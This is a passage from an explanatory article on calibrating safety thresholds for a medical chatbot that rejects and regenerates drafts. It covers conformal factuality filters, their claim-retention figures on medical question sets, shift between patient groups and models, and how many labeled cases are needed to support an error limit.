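which is slightly more than 0.5. (The unsafe draft counts as 0 here because the system would send the fallback instead.) With more attempts remaining, the advantage of trying again is larger.

The table compares four rules by their average value to the patient, after subtracting the cost of every attempt.

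| Rule | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release any draft worth 0.5 or more | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Release only a draft worth 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Wait for 0.9, but accept 0.5 on the last attempt | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wait for 0.9, then release the best draft so far | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The last rule does best because software can store a rejected draft. A system that discards its drafts may reject one worth 0.5, then write an unsafe one on the last attempt and have to use the fallback. Storing drafts takes almost no memory, so a developer has little reason to discard one that is better than the fallback.

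The threshold also depends on how much value is lost with each attempt. If that loss were 0.20 or more, perhaps because the patient has urgent symptoms, the system should release any draft worth 0.5.

All of this assumes that the drafts are independent and the scores are accurate. In practice, answers released on later attempts are riskier. In the earlier example with a mix of easy and hard questions, 12% of the answers released on the second attempt were unsafe, which is too risky if the break-even risk is 10%. The threshold might therefore need to rise with each attempt, not fall. Developers can check this by tabulating scores and risks separately for each attempt number.

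### Conformal calibration, step by step

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from labeled past cases so that an error rate stays under a chosen limit. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to text from language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their filter deletes doubtful claims from an answer, and developers set its cutoff like this:

1. Collect past answers, split each into separate claims, and label every claim correct or false.
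2. Score every claim with the validator.
3. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff that would have removed all its false claims.
4. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest. To keep 90% of answers free of false claims, take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of past answers.
5. In new answers, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff.

With 99 past answers, the filter sorts their cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the 90th. If a new answer resembles the old ones, the cutoff it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in that order, so the chance that it needs a cutoff no higher than the 90th is 90%. This holds even if the validator is bad, but the filter then deletes much more.

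Suppose an answer contains four correct claims, scored 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60, and a false one scored 0.80. The lowest cutoff that removes the false claim is just above 0.80, which also removes two correct ones. The final cutoff has to work for 90 answers out of 100, so it depends on the few answers in which a false claim scored very high, and every other answer loses correct claims as a result.

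### How many claims survive

The loss can be large. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this kind of filter on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to MedLFQA, a collection of medical question sets. With a 90% target and a standard method of scoring claims, the filter kept 24% of the claims. Training a score that combined four existing ones raised this to 39%.

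They also tried the reverse, fixing the share of claims kept at about 70% and calculating what guarantee the filter could then offer. The guarantee ranged from 50% to 85%, depending on the question. When someone asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, a 90% guarantee meant deleting nearly the whole answer. The filter could keep nearly all of it with a 63% guarantee, but that left up to a 37% chance that the patient would read something false.

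*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that keeps more claims. Three language models estimate the probability that each claim is true. In the basic version, the filter starts with the most certain claim and multiplies the probabilities as it adds others, stopping before the product falls below the cutoff. With claims at 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, the product is 0.92 after three claims and 0.74 after four, so a cutoff of 0.90 keeps three. The cutoff thus depends more on how plausible the kept claims are as a group and less on a single false claim with a high score.

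The table shows the share of all claims that survived in their test on MedLFQA.

| Method | 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for every answer | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Cherian and colleagues' method | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Noh and colleagues' method | 71% | 50% | 30% |

Raising the target from 80% to 95% more than halved the number of surviving claims, even with the best method. The exact figures depend on the setup. A method that kept 39% of claims in the original study kept 31% when Noh and colleagues used it.

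These figures count all claims, not only correct ones. If nearly all the surviving claims are correct, the share of correct claims that survive must be somewhat higher than they suggest. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it, so a true statement that the reference answer didn't mention could count as false and make the filter stricter than necessary. The answers also came from an old model, and a filter should delete less from a model that makes fewer mistakes.

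In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured how many correct claims their filter removed from long answers about topics such as cities, films and historical events. With a target of only 80%, it removed 82% of the correct claims written by Mistral 7B and 81% of those written by Gemma-3 12B. Adjusting the cutoff to each question changed these figures by less than one percentage point. None of the long answers was medical, so the loss in medicine could be quite different.

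### Empty answers count as successes

An empty answer counts as free of false claims, so a filter can meet its target by deleting everything. Suppose a filter returns nothing for 60 of 100 questions, and 10 of the other 40 answers contain a false claim. Then 90% of all its answers count as free of false claims, but the figure is 75% for the non-empty answers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, proposed reporting both the share of answers that aren't empty and the accuracy of those answers. They also measured whether the filtered text still contained enough correct information to answer the question. They tested systems that write from retrieved reference texts, using biographies, mathematics problems and general questions, but no medical data. At high factuality targets, the filters often returned too little to be useful. Using a larger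 model to score the claims didn't reliably help.

In a medical system, the fallback is equivalent to an empty answer, and so is a draft that only tells the patient to see a doctor. Anyone reporting a conformal guarantee on unsafe releases therefore needs to report recall as well.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients are pregnant and they all get answers with false claims, the guarantee still holds as long as about 95% of the other answers contain no false claims. Cherian and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual patient without strong assumptions about the data.

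It's also an average over the different sets of past cases that developers might have collected. With a 90% target and 100 cases, a particular system's true rate would typically be within about three percentage points of the target. With 1,000 cases, it would typically be within about one.

Most importantly, the guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Noh and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by calibrating on mostly easier medical answers and testing on answers more likely to contain false claims. The target was for 80% of answers to be free of false claims, but only 65% to 77% were, depending on the group. When they gave more weight to past cases that resembled the new ones, the range rose to 75% to 84%. But in the group that had been furthest below the target, the share of claims kept fell from 77% to 56%.

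Switching to a new model can have the same effect as switching to new patients. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters on claims from GPT-4, then applied them to claims from a small open model, Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, with the largest drop in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data fixed this, but left many more answers empty.

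A hospital that calibrates a chatbot's threshold on adults can't assume that the same threshold works for children. The chatbot's developers should also recalibrate whenever they change the model, the prompt, the validator or the guideline that defines a valid answer.

### Calibrating the whole loop

These studies calibrate filters that can only delete text. The proof by Cherian and colleagues requires that deleting more text never makes the error worse, which is true if the error is a false claim in the answer. A reject-and-regenerate loop can violate this requirement.

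Suppose the model's first draft is valid and scores 0.85, and its second is unsafe but scores 0.92. If τ is 0.80, the patient gets the valid draft. Raising τ to 0.90 harms this patient, because the system then rejects the valid draft and releases the unsafe one.

Calibrating on single drafts also doesn't account for retries, which give unsafe drafts more chances to get through. If a developer chose τ so that 5% of single drafts were unsafe but still released, the rate of unsafe releases in use would be higher than 5%.

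Developers should calibrate the threshold on the answers that reach patients. For each past case, they can have the model write as many drafts as the loop allows and ask clinicians to label every draft and the fallback. They can then calculate which of these answers each threshold would have released. Because a stricter threshold isn't always safer, they should choose τ on one set of cases and test it on another.

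### Limiting needless interventions instead

Most thresholds limit how often unsafe drafts get through. A developer can instead choose a threshold that limits how often the system interferes with safe drafts.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, apply a safety cutoff while the model is writing. For each candidate token, a small classifier estimates the chance that the finished response will be safe. If the estimate is below a cutoff c, the software draws another token. If every candidate fails, it uses the one with the highest estimate.

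They prove a limit on the share of safe responses that this filter would disturb. If the estimates are exact and the model answers every prompt safely with probability p, the share is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

If the estimates were exact and p were 0.8, a cutoff of 0.2 would disturb at most 6.25% of safe responses, and a cutoff of 0.5 at most 25%. Real estimates aren't exact, so Einbinder and colleagues calibrate the cutoff c on a set of responses already known to be safe.

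On HH-RLHF, a set of general chat prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless responses from 84% to 93.5%. The limit on needless interventions in that test was 45%. A changed response isn't necessarily worse, but a medical developer would want a much lower limit. The experiments used no medical data, and a language model judged which responses were harmless.

The same idea works for whole drafts. If we set τ at the fifth-lowest safety score among 99 valid drafts, a new valid draft has a 5% chance of scoring below τ, provided it resembles the old ones. This controls false rejections on any one attempt, but it doesn't control unsafe releases.

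Before release, a developer can calculate both limits on τ and compare them. Suppose τ must be 0.62 or lower to keep false rejections under 5%, but 0.90 or higher to keep unsafe releases under 1%. No threshold meets both requirements, so the developer needs a better validator, a better model or a clinician.

A third possible target is recall. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, calibrate a system that shortens a document by deleting sentences. The developer might require, for example, that 80% of summaries keep at least 80% of the important sentences. In one test with those settings, on conversations between doctors and patients, the system could delete only 8% to 22% of the sentences, depending on how it scored them, partly because GPT-4o mini had labeled 81% of all sentences important. A developer could calibrate a medical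 filter the same way, given a list of valid recommendations for each past case.

### One threshold or several?

The break-even rule implies different thresholds for different kinds of advice, because the possible harm differs so much. The ratios in this table are invented.

| Recommendation | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Release if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| Go to hospital if the child has trouble breathing | Equal | 50% |
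| A common antibiotic at its usual dose | 9 times | 10% |
| A strong opioid for a child | 99 times | 1% |

Applying the 1% error limit to all advice will make the system withhold a lot that is harmless, while a 10% limit will let it release opioid doses that are far too risky. Cherian and colleagues mention that developers could set a stricter limit for high-stakes questions, but they didn't test this.

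Patient groups may need different thresholds even when the stakes are the same, because a given score can correspond to different risks in different groups. If the validator often misses dose adjustments, a draft that scores 0.90 might have a 5% chance of being unsafe for most adults but a 20% chance for patients with kidney disease. A 10% limit on risk would then require a higher τ for the kidney patients.

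Such differences can be large. In the MedLFQA test, Noh and colleagues sorted answers by features that suggest false claims, such as length and words like "always". With a single cutoff and a target of 80% of answers free of false claims, 84% of the low-risk answers were free of them, compared with 73% of the high-risk ones. Separate cutoffs brought both groups within about one percentage point of the target.

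Rubashevskii and colleagues found an even wider range with Gemma-3 12B. A single cutoff left 88% of answers about movies free of false claims but only 65% of answers about artworks. Adjusting the cutoff to each question narrowed the range across topics to 78–81%. They also tested multiple-choice exam questions, where the aim is to keep the right answer among the options. With a single cutoff, results differed even between two medical subjects, exceeding the target on "professional medicine" and missing it on "clinical knowledge".

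Even with equal error rates, however, some groups can receive less advice than others. At a 90% target, the separate cutoffs kept 41% of the claims in high-risk answers, compared with 50% overall. If a validator judges drafts for pregnant patients poorly, a separate threshold will protect those patients from unsafe drafts by giving them the fallback more often. Giving them more advice without reducing safety requires a validator that scores their drafts more accurately.

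Neither study grouped people by age, pregnancy or illness, so neither measured how much a medical chatbot's threshold should vary between patients. A separate threshold for each group would also require labeled cases from that group, and a small group may not have enough.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a developer runs the finished loop on n new cases and finds no unsafe releases. If the true rate of unsafe releases were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 cases with no unsafe releases therefore support the claim that the true rate is under 1%, with 95% confidence.

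One failure raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two raise it to 628. To support a rate under 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. Testing 59 valid drafts with none blocked supports a false rejection rate under 5%.

Even a good system can easily fail the 300-case test. If its true unsafe rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure. Developers should plan to label many more than 300 cases.

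Conformal calibration can work with fewer cases, but its guarantee is weaker. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of past cases, so it doesn't give 95% confidence in one particular system. A 1% limit requires at least 99 cases, because with fewer the only cutoff the method can guarantee is one that blocks everything. Kuwahara and colleagues used 100 calibration cases and found that 50 gave comparable results, but they were aiming for higher error rates, such as 10% or 20%.

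The cases also have to be independent and typical. Five versions of the same patient's question don't count as five cases, and 300 easy questions show nothing about hard ones. If the developer wants the 1% claim to hold separately for children, pregnant patients, patients with kidney disease and everyone else, it needs at least about 300 cases for each group, or 1,200 in total.

Listing what a good answer should contain would take about 38,000 physician ratings for 300 cases, at the rate Wu and colleagues needed. Checking only whether the released answer is unsafe takes much less work, so developers will be tempted to measure unsafe releases but not recall.
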